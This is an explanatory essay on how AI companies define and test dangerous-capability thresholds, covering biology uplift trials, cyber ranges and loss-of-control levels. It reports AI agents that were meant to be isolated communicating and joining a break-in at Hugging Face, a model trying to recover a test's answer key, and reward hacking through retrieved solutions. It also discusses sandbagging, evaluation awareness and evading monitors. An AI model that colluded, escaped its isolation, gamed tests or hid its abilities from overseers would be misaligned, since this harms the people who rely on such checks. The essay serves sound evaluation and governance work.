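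Google reasons this way when it recommends how well developers should protect a model's weights from theft. It considers a moderate level of security enough for a model that greatly helps cyber attackers, because defenders can automate their work too and society can adapt. It thinks stricter security would probably harm innovation too much to be justified. For a model that could fully automate the work of any of Google's own AI research teams, it recommends exceptional security despite the harm to innovation. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include all four companies, makes a similar case for the "if-then" form of these policies. It argues that waiting for a threshold keeps a company from adding safeguards too early, while agreeing on the threshold in advance makes the company less likely to add them too late.

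Because the concern is added harm, a threshold could instead be written directly in terms of risk. A risk threshold states how much risk is too much, whereas a capability threshold names an ability. For example, a risk threshold might limit how many percentage points a model may add to the chance of criminals causing a certain amount of economic damage. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung, 2024) argues that risk thresholds are more principled, because risk is what people care about, but much harder to apply reliably. It recommends that companies set a risk threshold first, use it to work out capability thresholds, and make most of their decisions with those.

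Suppose, for example, that a company decides its model may add at most one successful attack of a certain size per thousand years, and it expects 20 groups a year to attempt such an attack. The model may then raise each group's chance of success by up to 0.001 ÷ 20 = 0.00005, or 0.005 percentage points. Experts estimate what a model would have to do to help that much, perhaps guide novices past a step where most of them fail, and the company uses that ability as its capability threshold. Testers can check for the ability without knowing how many groups there are.

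However, the number of groups affects where the threshold should go. If there are 200, the permitted increase falls to 0.0005 percentage points, and the company's threshold is ten times too generous. A company is unlikely to know this number well. The Frontier Model Forum notes that nuclear engineers can often estimate risks from records of how often components fail, while AI developers rely mostly on qualitative judgement, and any numbers they have often come from experts. This supports Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung's advice to treat risk thresholds as a foundation and not as the everyday test.

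Neither kind of threshold needs to distinguish a model's reasoning from its recall, because a fair baseline already includes whatever an attacker could have found in a library.

### Who decides that a model has reached the threshold

Cost also gives a company a reason not to find that its model has crossed a threshold. Williams and Freund report that Anthropic gave this as one justification for rewriting its policy. Under the old version, reaching a higher threshold would have required very costly safeguards or even a pause in development. Not declaring that a model had reached one could have misled the public about the risk.

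Outcome wording leaves room for such an incentive to influence decisions, because the companies themselves judge what counts as "meaningful" help. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, the company's leaders accept or reject it, and a board committee oversees the process. OpenAI describes the finding as a "holistic judgment" based on all the available evidence. In its later governance framework, OpenAI adds that some tests can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but that a high score on them doesn't establish that it has. This is sensible as measurement, since each test covers only part of the outcome, but it also means that no test score forces the company to act. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 text, calls the new structure more sensible than the old one, but objects that OpenAI generally doesn't say how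 sure it must be that its safeguards work. It concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

Anthropic describes a "zone of ambiguity" in its evidence about biological risk. Its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue convincingly that the risk is low. But passing those tests doesn't show that the risk is high, because a person using such a model may still fail in the laboratory. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

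Anthropic had similar trouble with a threshold for models that could do the work of a junior AI researcher. In February 2026 it concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this threshold, but said that ruling it out required judgements "more subjective than we would like". So it published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway, as it had promised to do for every later model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. This was sensible, because a company that can't tell whether a model has reached a threshold can still do some of what reaching it would require.

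Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite included a threshold for AI that would double the rate of progress in AI. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either the growth of models' abilities or the productivity of researchers. Researchers could become twice as productive without doubling the growth of models' abilities, since they may still have to wait for computers. In April, Anthropic specified that it meant the growth of abilities.

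A different sort of definition wouldn't necessarily leave less discretion. "Understands virology" would leave more, because people would argue about both what understanding is and whether the model has it. A fixed score would leave very little. If Anthropic had promised to add safeguards to any model that scored above 80% on a certain virology exam, nobody could dispute which models qualified. But the exam would only be a stand-in for the harm, and a company could satisfy the rule while missing the danger, or add safeguards to a model that had merely learned the exam. A fixed score hides this gap between the test and the world, which Kane would place in the step of extrapolation, while an outcome threshold requires someone to make a judgement about it.

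The more useful remedy is to decide in advance what happens when the evidence is unclear. OpenAI says it has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it couldn't rule this out, even without direct evidence that it had. If a company makes this a rule, it no longer benefits from vague wording or slow experiments. But it will also put expensive safeguards on some harmless models, losing part of the savings that made an outcome threshold attractive. It also keeps most of its discretion if it can choose when to follow the rule.

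### When success means that nobody notices

Google, Meta and OpenAI change their usual wording when they describe models that might deceive the people testing or supervising them. These descriptions concern loss of control, which Meta defines as people losing the ability to direct, modify, contain or shut down AI systems, with no feasible way to regain it.

Google has a tracked level, its category for less severe risks, for "stealth and situational awareness". It defines stealth as the ability to get around basic oversight, and situational awareness as the ability to discover and use relevant details of the setting the model is running in. A model reaches this level when its "instrumental reasoning abilities", roughly its ability to work out what steps would serve a goal, enable enough of both that Google can't rule out the model significantly undermining human control.

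For loss of control, Meta's outcomes are failures of two means of control, the company's ability to evaluate a model's safety before release and its ability to monitor the model afterwards. Meta doesn't try to list the catastrophes that an uncontrolled AI might cause, because many of them may be impossible to foresee. It argues that many paths to loss of control pass through one or more of the same failures, and assumes that catastrophic harm would eventually follow. In one of its threat scenarios, a model's behaviour in tests consistently fails to predict its behaviour in use. Meta lists evaluation awareness among the abilities that would make this possible. A model with this ability can tell that it is being tested, what the test is for, and what the result could mean for its own deployment.

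Sandbagging ordinarily means deliberate underperformance. OpenAI defines it as the ability and propensity to respond to evaluations in a way that differs significantly from performance under real conditions, which makes the evaluations invalid. In 2025 it made sandbagging a research category, along with models undermining their safeguards, but did not set a threshold. Its 2026 governance framework adds three exploratory tiers for loss of control. A model in the lowest tier shows basic situational awareness when testers draw it out, and deceives people only in narrow scenarios that strongly prompt it to. A model in the highest tier has enough situational awareness and stealth that monitoring can't reliably detect or rule out an escape from human control.

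Defining the misuse thresholds by outcomes works because success is visible, at least in principle. For example, observers can check whether a program has broken into a computer. But if a model successfully conceals something, observers see exactly what they would see if there were nothing to conceal.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much difference this makes. Suppose a tester thinks there is a 10% chance that Ana can open a certain lock, and that if she can, she has a 5% chance of failing on any given day. Ana tries and fails. The tester's estimate should fall to (0.1 × 0.05) ÷ (0.1 × 0.05 + 0.9 × 1), or about 0.6%. Now suppose a bank thinks there is a 10% chance that Ana has been entering its vault at night, photographing documents, and leaving without a trace. Inspectors search the vault and find nothing. If she has been there, they were certain to find nothing. If she hasn't,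 they find nothing 95% of the time, because they occasionally mistake an old scratch for a break-in. The search should therefore not reassure the bank, whose estimate should rise slightly to (0.1 × 1) ÷ (0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.95), or about 10.5%.

Testers can make concealment produce a visible outcome by instructing a model to hide something and seeing whether colleagues who don't know about the instruction find it. OpenAI's example for its lowest tier is this kind of instructed concealment, a model that may subtly underperform when told to. The result gives evidence of whether the model can hide something, but it doesn't show whether the model would do so without the instruction.

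For a misuse threshold, the company only has to ask whether the model would be useful to a criminal, because the criminal supplies the intention. When the danger comes from the model itself, the company also has to ask about the model's tendencies. OpenAI therefore includes both ability and propensity in its definition of sandbagging, and Google may accept the risk from a model at its stealth level if it judges the model very unlikely to have the necessary propensities. Meta includes results on tests of behaviour among its conditions for accepting a risk. Its illustrative figures, which it may revise, are at least 40% on MASK, a test of honesty, and at most 50% on a test called Agent Misalignment.

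Even here, most of the mental vocabulary describes results. Google defines situational awareness and stealth by what a model can find out and get around, so a model that did these things without anything we would call awareness would still qualify. "Instrumental reasoning" is an exception. Read literally, it would exclude a model that escaped supervision with a memorised trick, although people would have lost control just the same. The phrase makes more sense as a warning sign. Google can observe how well a model plans in ordinary tasks, where the model has no obvious reason to hide its ability, and good planning is probably necessary for sustained concealment. Google seems to use the reasoning as evidence for an outcome it does not expect to observe directly.

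All three companies also include their own uncertainty in the definition. Google's level applies when the company "cannot rule out" that a model could undermine human control. In its more demanding tests, Meta counts a model as able to evade its monitors if the company can't rule this out with reasonable confidence, and OpenAI's highest tier has similar wording. Whether a model meets these conditions therefore depends partly on how well the company monitors it. The same model could meet one of them this year and not the next if its developer had found a better way to monitor it, and a developer that neglected its monitoring could not treat a lack of detected problems as evidence that the model was below the threshold.

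## Uplift trials: measuring the outcome in people

For a misuse threshold, an uplift trial is more direct than testing the model alone. Researchers give one group of people a model, give a similar group the same resources without the model, and count how many in each group finish a task. The difference between the groups is the uplift.

### How a trial works

The design of uplift trials comes from medicine. Researchers recruit people who resemble the actor in a threat scenario and randomly assign them to groups, called arms. If people could choose, the most motivated might all join the group that uses the model, and researchers couldn't tell whether motivation or the model's help had affected the results.

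In most trials, the control arm may use the internet but not chatbots, while the other arm may use both. The control arm sets the baseline, which in these trials is close to Google's baseline, which also excludes generative AI. To measure what a new model adds to the chatbots people already have, a company would need a third arm with those older chatbots.

Judges then decide which participants succeeded. A judge who knows who had a model might score those participants more generously, so careful researchers hide the assignment from the judges, a practice called blinding. They can't blind the participants, who know whether they have a chatbot.

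Suppose each arm has 100 people, and 20 succeed with the model and 10 without it. The risk ratio is 20% divided by 10%, or 2. A ratio of 1 would mean the model made no difference. Another 200 people would give a slightly different ratio, so researchers also report a 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true ratios that fit the data. Here it runs from about 0.99 to 4.05, so the model may have made no difference or may have quadrupled people's chances of success. An interval that includes 1 therefore doesn't show that a model is useless. For safety, the top of the interval matters most, because it is the largest increase that the researchers haven't ruled out.

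### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Active Site, a research nonprofit, ran the largest public trial of this kind in a biology laboratory between June and August 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. Earlier laboratory trials had ten participants or fewer. Most of the 153 participants in this trial were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. They attended up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks.

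Each participant worked alone on five tasks: micropipetting (measuring tiny volumes of liquid), cell culture, molecular cloning, virus production and RNA quantification. Cell culture, cloning and virus production formed a core sequence that stood in for rebuilding a virus from its genetic code. The researchers used low-risk materials and kept the tasks separate so that nobody built a dangerous virus, which means even this trial in people relied on proxy tasks.

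Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions. They had to work out which equipment and materials they needed, and they could try as often as they liked. Everyone had four hours of training in using language models before an independent statistician randomly assigned 77 of them to the model arm and 76 to the internet arm. The internet arm could use search engines, YouTube and online textbooks, and could read forums but not post on them. The model arm could also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety filters that normally screen requests about dangerous biology.

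Participants handed in their samples under secret codes. Two couriers, who took no part in the judging, mixed the samples from both arms before the staff assessed them. The main outcome, which the researchers had registered in advance, was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people in the model arm did so, as did five of the 76 in the internet arm.

| Task | Model arm | Internet arm | Risk ratio (95% interval) |
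|---|---|---|---|
| Micropipetting | 82% | 78% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Cell culture | 69% | 55% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Molecular cloning | 16% | 18% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Virus production | 18% | 12% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| RNA quantification | 10% | 7% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |

The interval allows for anything from a large reduction in success to a 2.6-fold increase, so the ratio of 0.79 doesn't establish that the models lowered success. The model arm's true success rate could be anywhere from 9.9 percentage points lower than the internet arm's to 6.9 points higher. If a company had set its threshold at an increase of five points, it couldn't determine from this trial whether the models had reached it.

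Hong and colleagues had expected 18.8% of the internet arm and 40.4% of the model arm to complete the sequence, far more than did. Their data rule out a gap that large. But so few people finished that, by their own calculation, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Cell culture came closest to showing a clear benefit from the model. Among the 128 participants who attended at least 35 sessions, 80% of the model arm succeeded, compared with 63% of the internet arm. Chance would rarely produce a difference this large, but the researchers tested several outcomes without adjusting for it.

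### Progress short of the endpoint

Completing the whole sequence is an endpoint measure, so it gives no credit to someone who masters two core tasks and fails the third. One or two lucky participants can also change the result when only about 6% of people succeed, as Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* explains.

Hong and colleagues therefore also divided the four main tasks, leaving out micropipetting, into 22 steps, from starting a task to finishing it, and counted how many people reached each one. The model arm was ahead at every step except the last step of molecular cloning.

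This is much weaker evidence than 21 heads in 22 coin tosses, because the steps within a task come in order and the same people pass through them. An arm in which more people start a task will tend to lead at the later steps too. The researchers allowed for this with a statistical model of the furthest step each person reached. They estimated an 81% to 96% probability, depending on the task, that access to language models helped people get further. That is decent evidence of some benefit, though it doesn't establish a large one.

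The result also depends a little on where the researchers set the threshold for success. Before the trial, they chose one intermediate milestone for each task. The model arm did better on the milestones for cell culture, cloning and RNA quantification, but ten people in each arm reached the one for virus production.

The researchers also pooled results from all five tasks to estimate the effect on a typical laboratory task of this kind. They estimated a 1.4-fold increase in success, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 86% probability that the true effect is positive. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than a planned one.

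Thresholds concern the final harm, so progress on earlier steps matters only if it makes causing that harm more likely. The model arm succeeded at cell culture about six days earlier than the internet arm, which might help because participants could use the extra time on the next task. But if a later step stops nearly everyone, reaching it sooner makes no difference. The two arms had only nine successes at the endpoint between them, too few to determine which possibility is closer to the truth.

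### Where the models went wrong

A null result may occur because laboratory work depends on manual skill, which no chatbot can supply, or because the chatbots gave bad advice. The measured outcome is the same in both cases, but if the advice was at fault, a better model could produce a different result the following year.

Hong and colleagues found signs of both. The models gave useful step-by-step instructions for cell culture but often made mistakes in cloning, where participants had to plan from genetic sequences. Participants in the model arm requested their first materials sooner than those in the internet arm, but the two groups requested the correct materials at similar rates. Participants in both arms named YouTube as the most helpful resource, which fits the idea that people learn manual skills best by watching. Participants who used the models more did no better at cell culture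 than those who used them less, and 40% of the model arm never uploaded a photograph to ask what was going wrong.

Hong and colleagues had recorded 56 people in the model arm as choosing the right materials for cloning. Only 12 finished the task, so the other 44 seemed to have known what to use but failed at the lab work. In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, researchers from the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the RAND Corporation, published *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, for which they read the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. Many of the 56 had asked for several materials at once, including wrong ones, which they then used.

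By the new count, 27 people used the wrong materials in their last attempt, and four more chose an unsuitable method. Only 29 could have succeeded at the hands-on part. Twelve of 29 is 41%, about twice the 21% that the original count implied. The mistakes came at a stage that needs only a computer, where a language model should be most useful. According to Rodriguez and colleagues, models from 2026 no longer make these mistakes and handle badly written questions better.

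Sixty of the 77 people in the model arm got as far as requesting materials. If good advice had put all 60 on the right path, and 41% of them had then succeeded, about 25 of the 77 (32%) would have finished the cloning task, compared with 18% in the internet arm. This rough estimate is probably too high, because the 29 who chose correctly may also have been the more careful workers. It also doesn't change the original comparison, in which the mid-2025 models did give that advice and people using them did no better at cloning than people without them.

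A company can apply its threshold to the models of 2025 without reading the trial transcripts. But to judge how long a null result will stay reassuring as later models are released, it needs to know why participants failed. The transcripts are response-process evidence, which shows how participants approached the task, much as a pupil's working does in a maths exam.

### Novices at a computer

People get much more from models when the whole task takes place on a screen. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices questions and computer tasks from eight biology benchmarks (standard sets of test problems), with up to 13 hours for some tasks. Ten people without a science background answered the written questions, alternating between using models and using only the internet. Another 47, with scientific training and some programming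 experience, mostly did one long task each under one of the two conditions.

After adjusting for differences between people and tasks, the researchers estimated that access to models raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. They describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, but 4.16 is an odds ratio. Odds compare successes with failures, so 5% accuracy means odds of 5 to 95, and 17% means 17 to 83. The odds rose about fourfold, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87, while accuracy rose about 3.4-fold. That is still a large effect, and the whole interval is well above 1, which would mean no effect.

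On a test about dangerous pathogens, the novices' average score rose from 0.10 to 0.41 with models, above the 0.31 that experts scored using the internet. The novices with models beat experts on three of the four benchmarks that had expert scores. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so part of the novices' lead may come from having more time.

The exception was a long virology design task, where people without models scored 0.58 and people with them scored 0.53. The researchers had given the participants the scientific paper on which the task was based, and they suspect that this removed the need for searching that a model would otherwise have saved. If so, the task is an example of how a generous baseline can make uplift disappear. The researchers had also accidentally left a required section out of the participants' instructions.

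A model working alone often scored higher than a novice working with models. On a molecular biology test, the best model got 0.49 by itself, while novices with access to several models averaged 0.25. So the novices failed to make full use of the models, at least on that test, perhaps because they distrusted correct answers. Four in five of the novices got direct answers to key questions from a model, and those who deferred more to the models tended to score higher.

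In a screen-based task, a participant can succeed by passing on what the model wrote. An outcome definition allows this, but an attacker also has to carry out the plan, and most participants in Active Site's laboratory never completed that part. The two studies are consistent if the models of 2025 greatly improved people's answers but only slightly improved their laboratory work. The studies differ in too many other ways, including their tasks and participants, for anyone to calculate the difference between those two effects.

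Before a release, AI companies mostly run screen-based trials, in which people write plans and graders mark them. In January 2024 OpenAI reported a trial of GPT-4 with 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. Experts with access to the model scored 0.88 points higher for accuracy on a ten-point scale, and students 0.25 points higher, but neither difference was statistically significant. Anthropic has run trials for several Claude models. Zhang and colleagues note that the results for Claude Opus 4 contributed to Anthropic's decision to apply stricter safeguards to that model. They also criticise earlier uplift studies for having as few as eight to ten participants.

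Anthropic later ran trials with experts. In its 2025 trial of Claude Opus 4.5, PhD-level biologists did 1.97 times as well on a virus-related planning task with the model as with the internet alone. In a 2026 trial of Claude Mythos Preview, people with access to the model earned 64% of the available marks, compared with 37% for the internet-only group. Graders still judged that none of the plans would fully work.

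A ratio of marks is hard to turn into a ratio of risks. A plan that earns 64% of the marks may be no more dangerous than one that earns 37% if it contains a single mistake that would make it fail. If the next model avoids that mistake, the danger could rise sharply while the mark barely changes.

### What forecasters expected

The Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to forecast Active Site's results before they were known. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that the median forecast was a 12% success rate with the internet and 27% with models. The actual rates were 6.6% and 5.2%.

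The superforecasters came closest, with median forecasts of 8% and 16%. The virologists overestimated novices most, with 30% and 40%, but they expected the smallest relative gain, about 1.3-fold against the superforecasters' twofold. The groups would therefore rank differently if the forecasts were judged by uplift instead of success rates. These groups are small, and the differences between them may be partly noise.

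The researchers also asked the forecasters for the probability that humans would cause a disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, that killed at least 100,000 people or did a trillion dollars of damage. Before they knew the results, their median answer was 0.3%. Three months later, 65 of the forecasters answered again, knowing the results, and the median fell to 0.2%. Twenty-six lowered their estimates, 30 kept them, and nine raised them.

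When the researchers asked the forecasters to imagine a repeat of the trial in which 25% succeeded with models and 5% without, their median estimate rose to 0.7%. A fivefold gain in laboratory success therefore roughly doubled their estimate of the outbreak risk. That seems sensible, because accidental outbreaks and attacks by skilled people don't depend on whether novices can follow a protocol.

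Their median forecast for the model arm in a real repeat was only 7% in 2026 and 11% in 2030. Rodriguez and colleagues have since published an account of the models' mistakes, which gives some reason to expect a higher figure.

### Novices or experts

Some critics think that novices are the wrong people to test. Experts know what to ask a model and can spot a wrong answer, so they should benefit first. If a company waits until a trial shows that untrained students can finish a dangerous workflow, these critics argue, people with more training may have been getting serious help for years. They also point to past attackers. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that tried to make biological weapons, had members with graduate degrees in science, and US investigators attributed the anthrax letters of 2001 to a senior government biodefence researcher.

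Defenders of novice trials reply that novices far outnumber experts. Suppose one person in a million would kill on a huge scale if they could. The United States has about 300 million people, of whom perhaps 200,000 have a doctorate in biology. That gives about 300 would-be attackers without the training and 0.2 with it. If a model raised each novice attacker's chance of success by only 0.01 percentage points, it would add 0.03 expected successes. Raising each expert attacker's chance by ten percentage points would add 0.02.

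This calculation assumes that experts are no more likely than anyone else to want to do harm. The anthrax letters are some evidence against that, and because the calculation includes so few experts, even one or two real cases would change the result a great deal. Expert attacks may also cause more harm when they succeed. So although the calculation supports testing novices, it doesn't justify relying on novice results alone for reassurance.

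Companies can't rely on inexperience to protect them either. SecureBio's Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that the simplest path to misusing biology requires only foundational laboratory skills, and that biosecurity professionals risk relying too heavily on people's lack of practice. Active Site's results are mixed evidence for this. More than half of the internet arm learned to grow cells within eight weeks, with no teacher and no model, but fewer than one in five people in either arm managed the cloning or the virus production.

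Trials with experts are harder to run because a new postdoctoral researcher and a professor with 20 years in virology differ far more than two undergraduates do, so a small trial could put the stronger experts in one arm. Researchers can reduce this problem with a crossover design, in which every expert does one task with the model and a similar task without it. Zhang and colleagues used a similar design with their ten non-scientists. Crossover works less well in a laboratory, because someone who learns a technique in the first round still knows it in the second.

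For novel weapons, even choosing an endpoint is difficult, because nobody can say in advance what success would look like. Luca Righetti, a senior author of the Active Site trial, makes this point in an essay published by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and adds that studies with a possible harmful use need closer oversight. The Active Site trial directly addressed one threat scenario, a novice doing laboratory work they could not otherwise do. It fits the thresholds that OpenAI and Anthropic set for people with basic training, but it gives almost no evidence about their thresholds for expert teams.

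Critics also doubt that the participants behaved like attackers. The participants worked for an hourly wage, which is weak motivation, and had only a few hours of training with the models. Both conditions probably lower the measured uplift. The participants also could not ask other people for help, such as by emailing a professor. This may raise the measured uplift, because an attacker without a model could get advice that the internet arm could not.

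### Old results and new models

Active Site's participants started in June 2025 with models such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. They got access to GPT-5 on day 28 of 39 and to Claude Opus 4.1 on day 35. By Righetti's count, companies launched four frontier models during the trial. By the time the paper appeared in February 2026, Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.6. Companies often plan to release a model only days or weeks after finishing it.

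Tests of the model alone can keep pace with releases, but they leave out the person who would have to use the advice. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes several new ones that OpenAI reported in November. In one, the model predicts which hypotheses unpublished experiments will support, using 21 results from seven academics. In another, it carries out as much as it can of a simulated laboratory workflow.

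If a trial shows that a model greatly helps novices, its more capable successors will probably help at least as much, unless their safeguards are better. A null result goes out of date sooner, because the next model may overcome whatever kept the tested one from helping.

Righetti proposes running large trials about twice a year to check the quicker tests that companies would still run on every model. Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million, less than the $2.9 million Righetti gives for LAB-Bench, a leading set of biology questions. Once researchers have recruited participants, adding another model costs little. Staffing was the bigger obstacle, since the trial needed four staff working on it for over a year.

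Righetti's condition for this plan is that the company must be able to reverse its decision. If people use the model through the company's own servers and a trial reveals a danger, the company can tighten its safeguards, though it will have run a higher risk for a few months. A company that has published the model's weights can't do that, because other people already have copies.

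## What a success on a test shows

Between large uplift trials, companies rely mostly on tests of the model alone. How much a success shows depends on how closely the test resembles the harm. If a model breaks into an exact copy of a bank's computer system, the bank knows its own system is vulnerable, however the model got in. If a model answers exam questions about breaking into computers, the bank still has to infer what the model could do to its system, and that inference depends partly on how the model got its answers.

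### When it has already happened

In July 2026, AI agents (models that use tools and work through long tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing their hacking ability. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), of the research organisations METR and Redwood Research, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another were communicating, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The attack itself showed that OpenAI's agents could break into a real company, so a proxy task was no longer needed to establish this.

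The break-in doesn't show that one agent could have done it alone. The agents ran on several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more persistent model that OpenAI used internally. Wijk and colleagues think the agents together reached milestones that no single agent of similar ability would have reached.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on cyber ranges, simulated networks that an agent has to attack from start to finish. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed every test on the most demanding range, which imitates a well-defended corporate network. These failures are compatible with the July break-in, because hundreds of cooperating agents can do more than one agent, and Hugging Face may have been an easier target. GPT-6.2 Astra completed all 12 of its tests on the same range. OpenAI had already placed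 an earlier version of Astra at its Critical level for cyber attacks.

Running a model on a cyber range is about as close to the harm as a legal test can get, but the range's designers decide how well to defend the simulated network. In spring 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported a significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks. But according to the journalist Tom Quinn, the institute couldn't determine whether the model could attack well-defended systems. Success on a range is good evidence about real networks that are no better defended than the simulated one.

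### Cheap attempts

People usually say that a model can do something only if it succeeds reliably, but a criminal may not need reliability. The calculation behind Meta's ten tries at each hacking puzzle works for any number of independent attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 0.02 and k = 100, the probability that all 100 attempts fail is 0.98^100, or about 0.13, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 87%.

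How worrying a 2% success rate is depends on how many attempts the attacker gets. At that rate, a thief whose third wrong try sets off the alarm has only about a 6% chance. Someone who needs weeks of laboratory work for each attempt also gets few tries, while someone attacking computers over the internet may get thousands for very little money. The attacker also has to notice which attempt worked, which is usually easier with a computer program than with a laboratory sample.

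Anthropic considered its Claude Mythos Preview model so good at hacking that in April 2026 it gave access only to selected organisations. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a research group's review of the public evidence, notes that Mythos Preview fully completed an AISI cyber range called Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts, while every other model failed all ten. Ten attempts are too few to estimate the success rate precisely, and by a standard calculation it could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. Even at 7%, another ten attempts would have roughly an even chance of producing at least one success.

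Testers also allow different numbers of attempts. In the benchmarks that Epoch AI reviewed, AISI scores single attempts, Anthropic gives a model eight tries at each task in one of its tests, and OpenAI allows 12 in one test and 16 in another. A model with an independent 10% chance of success on each attempt would score 10% with one attempt, 57% with eight, 72% with 12 and 81% with 16.

Attempts by language models often aren't independent, however. On SRE-Bench, a test of working out what a program does without seeing its source code, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% of the tasks on its first attempt and 68.7% within four, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. If the attempts were independent, it would be expected to solve 96% within four. The gap is probably because the average combines tasks the model nearly always solves with tasks it nearly always fails. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier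 AI Models* reports that, on software tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Extra attempts help mainly with the mixed group.

Whether this protects anyone depends on what the attacker wants. Suppose Ben has memorised 2% of the locks in a city. If he tries one door a hundred times, his chance of getting in is still 2%, because either he knows that lock or he doesn't. If he tries a hundred doors chosen at random, his chance of opening at least one is 87%. Persistence therefore helps a thief a lot if he would rob any bank, but not at all if he wants to rob a particular one.

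### A better model or a bigger budget

A real success on a test proves that a model has an ability, but most company thresholds depend on how much the model adds to what people could already do. Epoch AI's review shows how hard it can be to judge that added ability from a test success. It separates two skills an attacker needs, finding a flaw in software and building an attack that uses it.

The evidence on building attacks is fairly clear. Epoch AI combined about 15 benchmarks into a single index and estimated that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of three to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

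The best models were already close to the top of existing benchmarks for finding software flaws, so Epoch AI looked at real discoveries. It counted the serious flaws recorded by 21 organisations, and the totals exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142% in April 2026 and by 262% in May. Counting these flaws doesn't require knowing whether the models reasoned or recalled. But Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million in free use of its models, and a team that can run ten times as many searches will find many more flaws even if each search is no more likely to succeed.

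Epoch AI points to some evidence that older models could have found many of the same flaws. The security startup AISLE says that even some small, openly available models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic used to demonstrate Mythos Preview. In curl, widely used software that other AI tools had already searched, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concludes that the model may be as good as an elite security researcher at finding flaws, but that its practical advantage over earlier models is unclear and may lie mostly in raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws are serious. Testing an older model on the same software with the same budget could settle this.

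### Answers the model had already seen

For biological weapons, testers can't stage anything as close to the harm as a cyber range, and even in cybersecurity, many tests are simpler. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which a model receives code with a flaw and succeeds by using the flaw to obtain a hidden piece of text. The model may reproduce a solution from its training data or, if the task wasn't there, find a description of the flaw online. Either way, the tester learns that the model can use flaws other people have discovered, but not whether it can discover new ones. Testers can prevent the lookup by cutting off internet access, but this makes the test less realistic because real attackers have it.

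A test of recall is enough for some purposes, because many computers run old software with unfixed flaws that a criminal can attack using a memorised method. To test for attacks on previously unknown flaws, testers need fresh tasks like the ones OpenAI built for Astra.

Copied answers can make up a large share of a good score. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), an overview for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes an audit by Cursor, a company that makes a coding tool. Cursor had a model review 731 runs of Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro, a test of software engineering. The reviewing model classified 63% of the successful runs as having retrieved a known solution instead of deriving one.

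Suppose a model solves 80 of 100 tasks and retrieves 63% of its solutions, so that it retrieves about 50 and derives about 30. It might also have been able to derive some or all of the solutions it retrieved, so its score without retrieval would be between about 30 and 80. The tester can narrow that range only by running the tasks again without giving the model access to the solutions.

Models sometimes look for a test's answer key. According to Rogero, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes worked out that it was taking BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online, and tried to recover the answers. It succeeded twice and failed 16 times. Finding and decoding an answer key takes research skill, which BrowseComp is meant to measure, but most questions people want researched have no answer key.

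### Good answers at the desk, few results in the laboratory

A model can also answer every question honestly and still be less useful than its score suggests. SecureBio and its collaborators published the Virology Capabilities Test in April 2025. Expert virologists wrote its 322 questions, many of them with images, about fixing virology experiments that have gone wrong. Virologists with internet access averaged about 22% on questions matched to their own specialities, and OpenAI's o3 scored about 44%. According to Luca Righetti's essay for METR, o3 outperformed 94% of the virologists in those direct comparisons.

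That summer, novices who could consult o3 and similar models were no more likely than the internet-only group to finish Active Site's sequence of laboratory tasks. An exam question identifies the experiment that went wrong and describes the result, while a novice working alone has to notice that something is wrong and work out which details to mention to the model.

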